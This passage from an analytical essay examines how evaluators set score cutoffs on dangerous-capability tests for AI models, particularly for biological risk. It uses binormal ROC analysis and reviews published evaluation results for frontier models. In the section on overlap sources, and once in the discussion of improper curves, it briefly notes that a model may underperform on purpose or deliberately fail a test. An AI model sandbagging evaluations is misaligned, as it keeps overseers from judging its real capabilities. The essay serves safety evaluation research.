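In the 2021 version, Al Labadi and colleagues show that the solution is a local minimum but don't compare its error rate with that of flagging nothing. De Paula, Mouriño and Domingues (2026) are more careful in *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection*. They note that a solution of the likelihood-ratio equation may not be the best cutoff, and their guarantee that it is the best applies only when the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score.

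In this example, the lower limit of a cutoff's useful range, false-alarm rate / (1 − miss rate), is smallest at a cutoff of about 51.4, where it equals 0.503. A single cutoff is therefore useful only if prevalence is above about 33.5%, not 30.9%. This minimum has no simple formula, so an evaluator has to find it numerically.

| Prevalence | Error if every model is declared safe | Cutoff from the formula | Error with that cutoff | Error with the best band of scores |
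|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30.0% | none | – | – |
| 32% | 32.0% | 53.7 | 32.9% | 31.7% |
| 35% | 35.0% | 49.8 | 33.9% | 33.1% |
| 40% | 40.0% | 46.0 | 34.5% | 34.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 41.0 | 32.9% | 32.7% |

Anyone who calculates these cutoffs should use the 2022 formula. The 2021 version omits (μ_D − μ_S)² from under the square root, although its appendix derives the condition correctly. At 50% prevalence, the omission moves the cutoff from 41 to 46. At 32%, it makes the quantity under the square root negative, so the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the equation has no solution.

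The cutoff also becomes very sensitive to prevalence near the limit. As prevalence rises from 30.9% to 32%, the solution moves from 58 to 53.7. De Paula and colleagues measure this sensitivity by how steeply the cost curve's derivative crosses zero at the cutoff. The variance of an estimated cutoff is inversely proportional to the square of that slope, and the slope is zero where the two solutions of the quadratic merge. An evaluator whose cutoff is close to the limit should therefore place little confidence in its exact value.

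### Flagging a band of scores

In the last column of the table, the evaluator flags every model whose score has a likelihood ratio above 1/Ω, wherever that score lies, rather than every model above a cutoff. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* explains that this kind of rule minimizes expected loss, whatever losses are assigned to the two errors. The rule is the same as a single cutoff when the ratio rises steadily with the score, but when safe models vary more, it flags only scores between the two solutions of the quadratic.

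At 32% prevalence, the band runs from 53.7 to 62.3. It catches 25% of dangerous models and flags 11% of safe ones, for an error rate of 31.7%. Declaring every model safe gives a slightly higher error rate of 32%, and no single cutoff does better than that. At prevalences between 30.9% and 33.5%, only a band improves on declaring every model safe, but it lowers the error rate by less than 3% in relative terms, a gain that even a modest testing cost would cancel out.

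Sacchetto and Gasparini (2018), in *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems*, argue that analysts should build ROC curves from the likelihood ratio. They complain that people use ROC curves that are not optimal, even though everyone agrees they should be. Their approach also covers tests on which the likelihood ratio rises and falls several times, where the best rule may use several separate score bands.

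A band is hard to defend as a safety policy, however. It flags a model that scores 60 and clears one that scores 65, although both scores are evidence of danger. The 65 is weaker evidence, and at this prevalence it is too weak to justify flagging the model. A developer whose model scored 60 could get it cleared by improving its performance on the dangerous task. The band also depends on the exact shape of the upper tails, where evaluators have the least data. It would be a mistake to adopt a band based only on a fitted curve.

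### When dangerous models vary more

Exchanging the two spreads gives the mirror image of this example. Safe models still average 40 and dangerous models 50, but the standard deviation is now 10 for safe models and 15 for dangerous ones. High scores can now be arbitrarily strong evidence of danger, but low scores can provide only limited evidence of safety.

The most reassuring score is 32, which favors safety by only 2.24 to 1. A score of 20 favors safety by 1.5 to 1, and scores below 15 favor danger. If Ω is above 2.24, no score is enough to clear a model. If Ω is above 1.99, no single cutoff is better than declaring every model dangerous. When Ω is between 1.99 and 2.24, the evaluator can do slightly better by clearing only models whose scores fall within a band. For example, the band runs from 27.7 to 36.3 when Ω is 2.125.

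This case matters more for tests of catastrophic capabilities, because a high cost ratio makes Ω large even when dangerous models are rare. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, an Ω of 1.99 corresponds to a prior of 1.95% and an Ω of 2.24 to a prior of 2.19%. An evaluator who thought a model had a 5% chance of being dangerous could not use this test to clear it. The most reassuring score would reduce the probability to 2.3%, but at this cost ratio it should be below about 1% before the evaluator clears the model.

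With equal spreads of 10, the same test would have no such limit. A small difference in spread is enough to create one, as the following figures show for a safe standard deviation of 10:

| Standard deviation of dangerous models | Most reassuring score | Strongest evidence of safety | Highest prior at which any score can clear a model (R = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
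| 11 | −8 | 11.9 to 1 | 10.6% |
| 12 | 17 | 3.7 to 1 | 3.6% |
| 15 | 32 | 2.2 to 1 | 2.2% |
| 20 | 37 | 2.4 to 1 | 2.3% |

As the difference in spread grows, the limit tightens quickly at first and then loosens slightly, because a large difference helps distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. When dangerous models' scores are scattered very widely, a score near the safe average is somewhat more reassuring.

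A larger gap between the means helps considerably. Suppose safe models average 40 with a standard deviation of 7.5 and dangerous models average 60 with a standard deviation of 12.5. The dangerous group is still much more spread out, but a safe model is now 12.3 times as likely as a dangerous one to get the most reassuring score. If clearing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as flagging a safe one, a low score could clear a model whose prior probability of being dangerous is as high as 11%.

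### Improper ROC curves

An ROC curve is *proper* if it is concave, meaning its slope never increases as the false-alarm rate rises. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) proves that a curve is proper exactly when the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises. Under the binormal model, the curve is proper only if the two standard deviations are equal, as Hanley (1996) notes in *The Use of the 'Binormal' Model for Parametric ROC Analysis*. Otherwise, it has a hook at one end, where it dips below the diagonal line for random guessing.

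In the example with the wider safe group, the curve crosses the diagonal at a cutoff of 70, and about 2.3% of each group scores higher. At any higher cutoff, the evaluator would flag a larger share of safe models than of dangerous ones. In the mirror case, the curve crosses at a cutoff of 20, and at any lower cutoff the evaluator would clear a larger share of dangerous models than of safe ones.

One way to judge the size of the hook is to divide the difference between the means by the difference between the standard deviations. According to *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, a paper on simulating diagnostic ratings, the curve is noticeably improper if the absolute value of this ratio is below 2, and a value of about 4 is typical of many studies. In both examples here, the absolute value of the ratio is exactly 2.

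The hook can be far too small to see even when no score can strongly favor safety. Suppose the standard deviations are 10 and 12 and the means differ by 10, which is 5 times the difference between the standard deviations. The curve then crosses the diagonal only after the evaluator has flagged all but one in 3.5 million safe models, but no score favors safety by more than 3.7 to 1. An ROC curve that looks proper is therefore poor evidence that a useful cutoff exists when Ω is large.

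Some statisticians doubt that the hook is real. *Chapter 13 Binormal model*, from an online textbook, calls improper curves a "fitting artifact" that modern curve-fitting methods can easily avoid. The objection is plausible for the most extreme scores. In the mirror case, the binormal model implies that a score of zero favors danger by nearly 8 to 1, which few evaluators would believe without a specific explanation, such as an AI model deliberately failing the test.

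Rejecting the hook doesn't necessarily remove the limit. The standard repair replaces the hooked part of the curve with a straight line, which gives the *concave hull*. In the mirror case, it treats all scores below about 38.5 as equally strong evidence. Together they favor safety by 1.99 to 1, the same limit that applies to single cutoffs. The limit disappears only if the lowest scores are much more reassuring than the binormal model implies, and an evaluator would need data on low-scoring dangerous models to show that.

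At 50% prevalence in the first example, the single cutoff is almost as accurate as the ideal band, with an error rate of 32.9% compared with 32.7%. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* also quotes a 2010 argument that using a score directly when its curve is not concave "must be considered irrational." That claim is too strong for a developer with an Ω between 0.5 and 2.

### Skewed scores

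The conclusions of the binormal model hold even if raw evaluation scores are not normally distributed, as long as the same order-preserving rescaling makes both groups normal. This is because the error rates available to an evaluator depend only on how the scores rank the models. Replacing each score with its logarithm, for example, moves the best cutoff but leaves its miss rate and false-alarm rate unchanged.

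Hanley tested how often a single rescaling can make both groups normal. He took pairs of clearly non-normal distributions and rescaled each pair so that the healthy group became normal. The sick group also came out close to normal. He judged the fit by eye, arguing that real samples are usually too small to identify the right scale.

Two of his pairs have an AUC of 0.8 and a steadily rising likelihood ratio, so their ROC curves have no hook, but both limit how strong the evidence from a score can be. In the first, scores follow exponential distributions, which peak at zero and have a long right tail, and the dangerous group's average is four times the safe group's. If the safe average is 1, the likelihood ratio at score x is 0.25·exp(0.75x). Even a score of zero favors safety by only 4 to 1, so no cutoff is useful when Ω is 4 or more. With a cost ratio of 100, Ω reaches 4 at a prior of 3.8%.

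The binormal model gives nearly the same answer here. A binormal test with safe scores of 40 ± 10 and dangerous scores of 54.3 ± 14.3 has an ROC curve that stays within six percentage points of the exponential one. Although the hook in the binormal curve is an artifact in this case, the limit on useful cutoffs is real, and no single cutoff on this test is useful when Ω is above about 3.6.

In the second pair, scores range from 0 to 1, like the share of tasks a model completes. Safe scores have a density of 2(1 − x) and dangerous scores a density of 12x²(1 − x), so the likelihood ratio is 6x². A score near zero is very strong evidence of safety, but even a perfect score favors danger by only 6 to 1. If both errors are equally bad, no cutoff is useful when prevalence is one in seven or lower.

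When Ω is extreme, the choice of cutoff depends on the slope at the ends of the ROC curve, and a good overall fit is weak evidence that the fitted slope there is right.

An evaluator who combines several tests into one score faces a similar problem. Yousef (2019), in *Prudence When Assuming Normality*, considers two classes, each with two normally distributed measurements, and combines the measurements into the ideal score, the log-likelihood ratio. The resulting scores are far from normal, since both distributions have a single tail and one looks almost exponential. The ideal score rises with the likelihood ratio by construction, so its ROC curve has no hook. But the score can't fall below about −2.5, so no result favors the less variable class by more than about 12 to 1. With only one of the measurements, the limit would be 3.7 to 1, so adding a second test loosens the limit but doesn't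 remove it.

Al-Labadi and colleagues had no useful cutoff in a real dataset that was not normally distributed. They used age to predict which of 646 men with COVID-19 would die, and 52 did. Survivors had a mean age of 49 with a standard deviation of 18 years, while those who died had a mean age of 68 with a standard deviation of 14. If missing a death and wrongly flagging a survivor count equally, flagging a man requires a likelihood ratio of at least 11.4. Under normal curves fitted to the data, the ratio never exceeds 5.9, so no age meets that requirement.

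The histograms clearly did not fit the binormal model, so they repeated the analysis with a method that allows for other shapes. The AUC was a respectable 0.81, and the new method gave a best cutoff, which the binormal model had not. But that cutoff was 85.5 years, above the age of every survivor, and its estimated miss rate of 92% made it nearly worthless.

They obtained more sensible cutoffs by ignoring prevalence and giving fixed weights to the two error rates. Equal weights (Ω = 1) gave a cutoff of about 65, which missed 37% of deaths and wrongly flagged 18% of survivors. At this prevalence, equal weights treat a missed death as about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. The data were no more informative than before, but they were useful at this cost ratio.

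### Heavy tails and mixed groups

Heavy tails, which make extreme scores more common than in a normal distribution, can impose limits even when the spreads are equal. De Paula and colleagues simulate scores from skewed distributions with various tail weights, the heaviest being that of a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom.

Suppose the weaker invented test follows the symmetric version of this distribution, with the same means of 40 and 50 and standard deviations of 10. The strongest evidence of danger is then a score of 63, and the strongest evidence of safety is a score of 27, each by 5.5 to 1. A single cutoff is useful only if Ω is between about 0.19 and 5.2. At a cost ratio of 100, a low score could clear a model only if its prior was below about 4.9%. The loss is modest, because even with normal scores the best cutoff at an Ω of 5.2 saves only about 4% compared with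 declaring every model dangerous.

The error in interpreting an individual score can be much larger. On the better test, with means of 40 and 60, a score of 90 favors danger by nearly 3,000 to 1 if scores are normal. With the heavier tails, it favors danger by only 13 to 1, less than the 27 to 1 for a score of 70 with the same tails. An evaluator who wrongly assumed normal scores would be far too confident about extreme scores, which would seem the most decisive.

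De Paula and colleagues suggest that the likelihood ratio may rise almost steadily in practice if the groups differ mainly in their averages. Their simulations can't show how often this is true, because the researchers kept only configurations in which the cutoff equation had a single solution. A safer check, whatever the distribution, is to calculate the expected loss at every possible cutoff and compare the lowest value with the expected loss of each blanket rule.

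A group can also be a mixture. Hanley suggests that sick patients' results may vary more partly because they combine several subtypes of disease. Dangerous models could also be a mixture if some refuse the tasks or if elicitation fails to bring out their abilities. Suppose 10% of dangerous models score exactly like safe ones for these reasons. Then any score is at least a tenth as probable from a dangerous model as from a safe one, so no score can raise the odds that a model is safe by more than a factor of 10.

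This limit doesn't depend on the shape of either distribution. With a cost ratio of 100, no score can clear a model with a prior above 9.1%. A score could clear a model with a prior of 50% only if fewer than 1% of dangerous models scored like safe ones. Making the test harder or longer wouldn't help unless it also changed how those dangerous models score.

### Ceilings and floors

Tests have a maximum score, and capable models may reach it. This ceiling compresses the scores of dangerous models more than those of safe ones, so the two groups' scores can differ in spread even when their underlying abilities are equally spread.

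Suppose the better test can't record anything above 60. Half of dangerous models and 2.3% of safe ones then get the maximum score, so that score is 22 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. The recorded scores have a standard deviation of 5.8 for dangerous models and 9.8 for safe ones. An evaluator who fitted normal curves to these means and standard deviations would calculate that no score could be more than 13.6 times as likely from a dangerous model. If both errors were equally bad, the evaluator would therefore flag no models at a prevalence below 6.9%, even though flagging those that reached the ceiling would be worthwhile at any prevalence above 4.4%.

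In this case, the binormal condition is too pessimistic. The ceiling still weakens the evidence from high scores, because without it a score of 70 would have favored danger by 55 to 1 and higher scores would have favored it by even more. Evaluators can avoid the undue pessimism by counting how many models of each kind reach the maximum instead of fitting a curve, but this doesn't recover the evidence lost to the ceiling.

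A floor has the opposite effect, which is more serious when misses are very harmful. If a test is so hard that half of safe models get the lowest possible score, the evaluator can't tell which fell well short and which nearly succeeded. On the weaker invented test, with a floor at 40, 16% of dangerous models would also get the lowest score. That score would favor safety by only 3.2 to 1, so with a cost ratio of 100, the evaluator could not clear any model whose prior probability of being dangerous was above 3.1%.

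## What is known about the scores of dangerous and safe models

To calculate a cutoff, an evaluator needs the mean and standard deviation of each group's scores. Ideally, these would come from models already known to be dangerous or safe, all given the same test under the same conditions.

Even a sample like that gives a much more precise estimate of the average than of the spread. On the better invented test, dangerous models average 60 with a standard deviation of 10. If an evaluator tested ten of them, the sample average would usually be within about six points of 60, which would move the midpoint between the groups by at most three points. The sample standard deviation, however, could easily fall between 5.5 and 14.5. If the safe group's standard deviation is 10, an evaluator who got 5.5 would conclude that no score could favor danger by more than 32 to 1, while one who got 14.5 would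 conclude that no score could favor safety by more than about 9 to 1.

The evaluator would need about 120 dangerous models to have an 80% chance of telling a standard deviation of 12 from one of 10, even if the safe group's standard deviation were already known. The models would also have to be reasonably independent, because several versions of one model count as little more than one observation.

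### The shortage of confirmed dangerous models

For biological weapons, evaluators may not have even one confirmed dangerous model. In its public summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic (2026) says that it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes CB-1. It reached a conservative verdict on Mythos 5.1 because the model was broadly more capable than earlier ones that it had treated the same way. It reasoned similarly about its later model Claude Opus 5.5. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it doesn't establish that any of these models is dangerous.

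Using such verdicts as labels would also be circular, because the verdicts depend partly on the scores. For example, Anthropic tested its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 for CB-1 with automated tests only, without trials involving experts or other participants. If an evaluator labeled every model that scored above 45 on the weaker invented test as dangerous, then checked the test against those labels, the cutoff of 45 would appear to make no errors, although its true miss rate and false-alarm rate are both 31%.

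Anthropic found that Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 all fell short of the CB-2 threshold, so it has no examples from which to estimate how a model above that threshold would score.

Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because an evaluator can check whether an attack works. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not identified, including some in widely used software and mobile systems. This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it does not demonstrate everything in OpenAI's definition of Critical.

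OpenAI has since placed GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at the same level, but three related models from one developer are still far too few to estimate the spread of scores. Confirming that a model is safe is also harder than confirming that it is dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol missed the flaws that GPT-6 Astra found, but it might have found other flaws with more attempts or better tools.

Evaluators have plenty of models that are almost certainly safe, such as small or old ones, but these are the wrong comparison for a new model close to the threshold. On the better invented test, the AUC is 0.998 when dangerous models are compared with obviously weak models that average 20, but only 0.92 when they are compared with safe models that average 40. A developer that validated its test on old models would greatly overestimate how well it separates the models that are hard to classify.

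### What current models score

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) contains the most detailed recent results from an independent evaluator. SecureBio, which specializes in biological risk, got access to the model about three weeks before its public release in November. It tested several variants with different safeguards, including a "railfree" one with no biological safeguards.

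One of its tests, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), consists of difficult questions drawn from research and laboratory work. A variant without biological classifiers scored about 61%, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. The baseline for human experts was 21.6%. The variant also scored about 61% on an updated version of the test that is harder to pass with shortcuts. It improved slightly on a test about human pathogens but did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialized biological knowledge.

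Two other tests required the model to carry out long tasks by itself. In one, it had to reproduce published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. The railfree variant scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, exceeding the published baselines in some cases. The other tested whether the model could evade the screening of DNA orders. The railfree variant scored 69.8%, compared with 72.8% for the railfree GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra was still highly capable but not a distinct step up in biology.

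OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for biological and chemical capabilities, one level below Critical. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for the two levels. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that results fell slightly on the High-level tests and rose slightly on the Critical-level tests. He doubts that the model belongs at Critical in biology, but he is not confident about this.

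*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several new evaluations that OpenAI also tried. In Bio-Probe, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In EUREKA-Bench, the model tries to invent methods for computational biology, which are graded separately for accuracy and novelty. In a third evaluation, by Sequitur Research, the model plans and runs several weeks of simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms. OpenAI says it does not yet know what result on this simulation would be concerning, so the test has no cutoff.

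OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new biological threats from a model without guardrails, using minimal prompts. They found the model weak at combining known concepts into creative or novel threats.

Anthropic also relied on expert judgement when it decided to treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 on evaluations related to novel weapons. Expert testers found that it struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented the literature because it had relied on abstracts, and made errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce specialists.

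The earlier verdict on Mythos 5.1 followed the same pattern. The model made modest gains on the automated CB-2 tests, but experts still found its ideas weak and its strategic judgement poor. Anthropic acknowledges "some uncertainty" about the verdict in the model's *System Card* (2026).

Outside reviewers agreed, based on the public evidence, that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of CB-2. Their agreement is a check on Anthropic's reasoning, not an independent measurement of the model. They objected that the decision depended too heavily on the subjective judgements of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, and noted that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks.

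A cutoff based on time saved might soon flag a model like Mythos 5.2, while one based on feasibility might be far from doing so. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's report on an exercise in which participants used the model to work on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Yet no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility.

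### Stand-ins for dangerous and safe models

Without confirmed dangerous models, evaluators can use human experts, whose ability they know, as a reference. Experts are suitable because the fear is that a model could supply their skills to people who lack them.

A cutoff at the expert baseline of 21.6% on the VCT would flag every model in a comparison that Anthropic published with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Scores in that comparison ranged from 40% to 57%, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the publication. For that group, the cutoff would give the same result as declaring every model dangerous. The same score can also mean very different things for a person and a model, since an expert who answers one in five of these questions correctly may still be able to do the laboratory work, while a model that answers three in five may not be able to guide a novice through it.

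Experts are more useful as a reference when they attempt the same long task as the model. In Anthropic's test of predicting function from biological sequences, Mythos Preview's average score beat the 75th percentile of leading US specialists in machine learning and biology, but did not consistently match the 90th. Anthropic can use this comparison to judge whether the model might replace scarce experts on that task, but not to determine how other models capable of replacing them would score.

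A model without safeguards better represents what a determined attacker might obtain. SecureBio's variants share the same underlying model, so differences between their scores come mainly from safeguards and testing noise. On the VCT, they scored between about 59% and 62% after SecureBio excluded refusals.

Refusals made a much bigger difference on the DNA screening test. The first variant without classifiers refused only 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them, as did every variant with full safeguards. If refusals count as failures, essentially the same model could score anywhere from zero to about 70%, depending on the variant. The variants that refuse still have the ability, so they are not a sample of safe models. They show how badly a dangerous model can score when an evaluator tests the wrong version.

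A developer could also cleanly test whether a benchmark detects hazardous knowledge by training two otherwise identical models, one with hazardous biological data and one without. But the model trained on that data might still be unable to help a novice build a weapon, and the other might find the missing knowledge by searching the internet. The two models could also differ more than borderline models do, which would make the benchmark seem better at separating dangerous models from safe ones than it is.

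Experts can also estimate what a dangerous model would score. Anthropic does this for a different risk, the automation of AI research. It built a test from engineering problems that its staff had solved, and it expects a model able to replace its researchers to reach 85%. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on the test.

An estimate like this gives a single score without a standard deviation. If 85% were the average for dangerous models and the standard deviation were 5 points, a dangerous model would almost never score as low as Opus 5.5. If the standard deviation were 15 points, about 2.6% of dangerous models would score that low, which could be too many for an evaluator with a high prior and a high cost ratio.

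### Benchmark scores and trials with people

Controlled trials come closest to testing the ability itself. Researchers give some participants access to a model and others only ordinary resources, then compare how well the two groups perform a task. The difference in performance is called *uplift*.

Anthropic ran a virology trial of this kind for Mythos Preview. *Section 2* reports that average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for participants who used Mythos Preview as an agent that could take actions by itself. Participants with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

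These results suggest that benchmark scores are a poor guide to differences in uplift. Mythos Preview's score of 57.4% on the VCT generally matched or only slightly exceeded those of earlier models, but its users had about a third fewer critical failures than users of Opus 4.6. With only two models compared, the difference in failures could partly reflect chance or differences in how participants used the models.

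In the studies that CSIS describes, access to a model helped people write protocols but had no significant effect in a laboratory trial with 153 participants. A benchmark that predicts the quality of a protocol may therefore not predict success in the laboratory.

A null result from a trial of this size doesn't rule out a substantial effect. If the groups had been equal in size and 10% of participants without a model had succeeded, the model would have had to raise the success rate to about 28% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The trial would probably have missed a doubling to 20%. It also used models from mid-2025, so its result is weak evidence of what a novice could do with one from late 2026.

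Researchers would need to run the same trial with many models to find out how well a benchmark predicts laboratory uplift. Testing twenty models with 153 participants each would require 3,060 people. A large trial of one model wouldn't be enough, because variation among its participants can't be used to estimate variation among models. Without such data, the correlation between benchmark scores and laboratory uplift is unknown. A VCT score is reasonable evidence that a model can answer hard virology questions, but much weaker evidence that it can help a novice complete the physical work.

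### Where the overlap comes from

Scores can overlap because the test is too short, because evaluators fail to bring out what a model can do, because many models reach the maximum, or because the test covers only part of the dangerous task. These problems affect the two distributions differently:

| Source of overlap | Likely effect on safe models' scores | Likely effect on dangerous models' scores |
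|---|---|---|
| Few test items | More spread out | More spread out |
| Weak elicitation | Somewhat lower | Much lower for some models, which widens the group downwards |
| A ceiling | Little change | Bunched together at the top |
| A test of knowledge alone | Much higher for some models, which widens the group upwards | Little change |

The effects of test length and ceilings follow from arithmetic. The effects of weak elicitation and knowledge tests are inferred, because there are no scores from a sample of confirmed dangerous models to check them against.

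A test with fewer questions separates dangerous and safe models less well because chance affects the scores more. If each model's score on the better invented test is the percentage of questions it would answer correctly in the long run, the AUC is 0.92. Chance would lower it to 0.90 with 100 questions and to 0.84 with 21, the number of results in Bio-Probe. Running the test repeatedly, as SecureBio did at least ten times for each VCT score, reduces the noise from inconsistent answers but doesn't correct for an unrepresentative sample of questions.

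A short test can also produce unequal spreads. The noise is greatest for a model that succeeds about half the time. On a test with 21 questions, its standard deviation is about 11 points for a model with a true success rate of 50% but only about 5 points for one with a rate of 5%. On a very hard test, where safe models fail almost everything and dangerous models succeed about half the time, having few questions therefore widens the spread of the dangerous models' scores more. Evaluations for the highest thresholds are likely to be hard and short. For example, Anthropic lists only two automated CB-2 tests in its report on Opus 5, one on designing RNA sequences and one on predicting whether the protein shell of a virus will package its genetic material.

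The same problem arises when evaluators convert results into a capability level. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* suggests grouping tasks by difficulty, measuring the success rate at each level, and finding the difficulty at which success falls to a preset rate, such as 10%. Scores are less likely to hit a ceiling or floor because the tasks cover a wide range of difficulty. But a model with a true success rate of 10% has about a 35% chance of failing all of ten independent attempts, and about a 4% chance of failing all of 30.

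Weak elicitation is more harmful when it affects only some models, because if it lowered every model's score by the same amount, the evaluator could lower the cutoff to match. In the exercise with Mythos 5.2, teams reported significant operational problems that Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools. Outside reviewers raised a similar concern about the RNA test for Mythos 5.1, estimating that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources.

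Suppose weak elicitation makes 20% of dangerous models score 20 points lower on the better of the invented tests, so that their scores are distributed exactly like those of safe models. The dangerous group's average falls from 60 to 56, and its standard deviation rises from 10 to 12.8. No score can now favor safety by more than 5 to 1, but an evaluator who fitted normal curves to these averages and spreads would calculate a limit of 9.5 to 1. At a cost ratio of 100, the evaluator would think a low score could clear a model with a prior probability of danger of up to 8.6%, when the true limit is 4.8%.

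A model may also underperform on purpose.

Dangerous models could also score low because they are dangerous in different ways. Irregular points out that several combinations of abilities may each be enough to carry out the same attack, and that a model poses the risk if it has any one of them. A test built around one combination would give low scores to models that rely on another. Like weak elicitation and refusals, this would extend the range of dangerous models' scores downwards, which makes it hard to clear any model when missing a dangerous one would do great harm. It is not known how common such models are.

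Anthropic's long virology tasks may once have separated stronger models from weaker ones, but they can no longer do so among its leading models. In the comparison published with Mythos Preview, models scored between 0.79 and 1.00 on these tasks, so the lowest score was just below Anthropic's 0.80 mark. Mythos 5.1's later scores were in the same range. The best scores on the VCT are about 62%, which leaves room for stronger models to score higher.

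**Tests of knowledge alone.** A model can know a lot of biology and still be unable to complete a dangerous project. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) argue in *LABBench2* that evaluators of scientific AI should measure whether a model can do meaningful work, not just its rote knowledge or reasoning. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks because benchmarks built on the charts and images that scientists select for publication may leave out the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of real laboratory work.

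If a test measures only knowledge, safe models that know a lot but can't apply it will get high scores. This probably brings the safe models' scores closer to the dangerous models' scores and spreads them further upwards, which limits how strongly a high score can indicate danger. GPT-6.2 Astra may already be an example, since it scored almost three times the expert baseline on the VCT but did poorly when experts asked it for novel threats.

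Ranking models by a single score can also make a less capable model look more dangerous than a more capable one. Anthropic judged that Haiku 5.5 was well below Mythos 5.1 in the abilities relevant to novel weapons. Yet Haiku did better than Mythos on the part of the RNA test that involved predicting the properties of sequences. It struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences.

### How gaps in testing delay detection

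These problems can also make evaluators slow to notice that new models have crossed a threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this delay in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place all dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity and assume that evaluators have tests for different points along it. An AI system fails any test above its true level. Below that level, tests may or may not detect what it can do. The measured danger is the highest level at which a test detects the capability, so it can never exceed the true level.

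Let y_t be the system's true level and r(u) the sensitivity of the tests at level u. The probability that the measured danger is no higher than y is then

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrating from y to y_t

The only tests that matter here are those between y and the system's true level, since all of them must miss. Setting y equal to the capability threshold, y*, gives the miss rate for a system at level y_t. If the sensitivity has a constant value k, this simplifies to

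miss rate = exp(−k × (y_t − y*))

A system that has only just crossed the threshold is therefore very likely to go undetected. If it is 0.1 above the threshold, the miss rate is 82% when k is 2 and 95% when k is 0.5. As systems become more dangerous, the miss rate falls, and the measured danger settles at an average of 1/k below the true level.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and danger that rises by one unit per time step. Their results correspond to sensitivities of 2 for strong tests and 0.5 for weak ones. They then reduce the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests:

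| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay if detected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | Below 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Weak at every level | 8% | 1.5 |
| Strong up to level 6, then almost none | 9% | Just under 0.5 |
| Weak up to level 6, then almost none | 41% | 1.27 |

The average delay is misleading by itself. Without the harder tests, the average for the weak tests falls from 1.5 to 1.27, but only because it leaves out the 41% of cases in which evaluators never notice the crossing. If the threshold is beyond the point where testing drops off, evaluators have a more than 80% chance of missing the crossing, even with strong tests at lower levels.

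Concentrating on the hardest tests instead delays detection. When Bova and colleagues make sensitivity low up to level 6 and high above it, strong tests still detect the crossing, but about one time step later. Until then, evaluators badly underestimate how dangerous the systems have become. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend balancing tests near the estimated frontier with tests for more severe capabilities.

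Their model also gives a reason to expect dangerous models' scores to be more spread out than safe models' scores. On the strong tests that have almost no sensitivity above level 6, a safe system with a true level of 4 has an average measured danger of 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A dangerous system with a true level of 8 averages only 5.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. Its scores vary more because the harder tests usually miss its most dangerous abilities but occasionally detect them. This result assumes an idealized set of tests, and no data show whether real evaluations produce the same difference.

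The model assumes that tests never produce false alarms, so it can't show how many safe models a more sensitive set of tests would flag. It also relies on a single scale of danger, which fits poorly with results such as Haiku 5.5's on the RNA test. Still, the risk it shows from uneven testing seems relevant to biology. Anthropic's leading models already score near the top on some CB-1 tests, while the decision about CB-2 depends mainly on a few experts. If a future model crossed CB-2, its automated scores might look much like those of models that had not.

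## How to form a prior for the share of dangerous models

Prevalence depends on which models the evaluator plans to test. Hugging Face (2026), a platform for sharing AI models, hosted more than 2 million public models in 2025. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) put the number of publicly available models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) at about 30. The EU's AI Act imposes extra requirements on developers of models above that level. If 15 models had some dangerous capability and all of them were among those 30, prevalence would be 50% among the 30 and less than one in 100,000 among the 2 million.

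The share of dangerous models may be close to 100% among the successors of a model that its developer already treats as dangerous. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and judged that its chemical and biological risk was no higher than that of the earlier Mythos 5. The company has so far judged that each model in this line falls short of CB-2, the higher threshold. A prior therefore has to specify a capability as well as a population of models.

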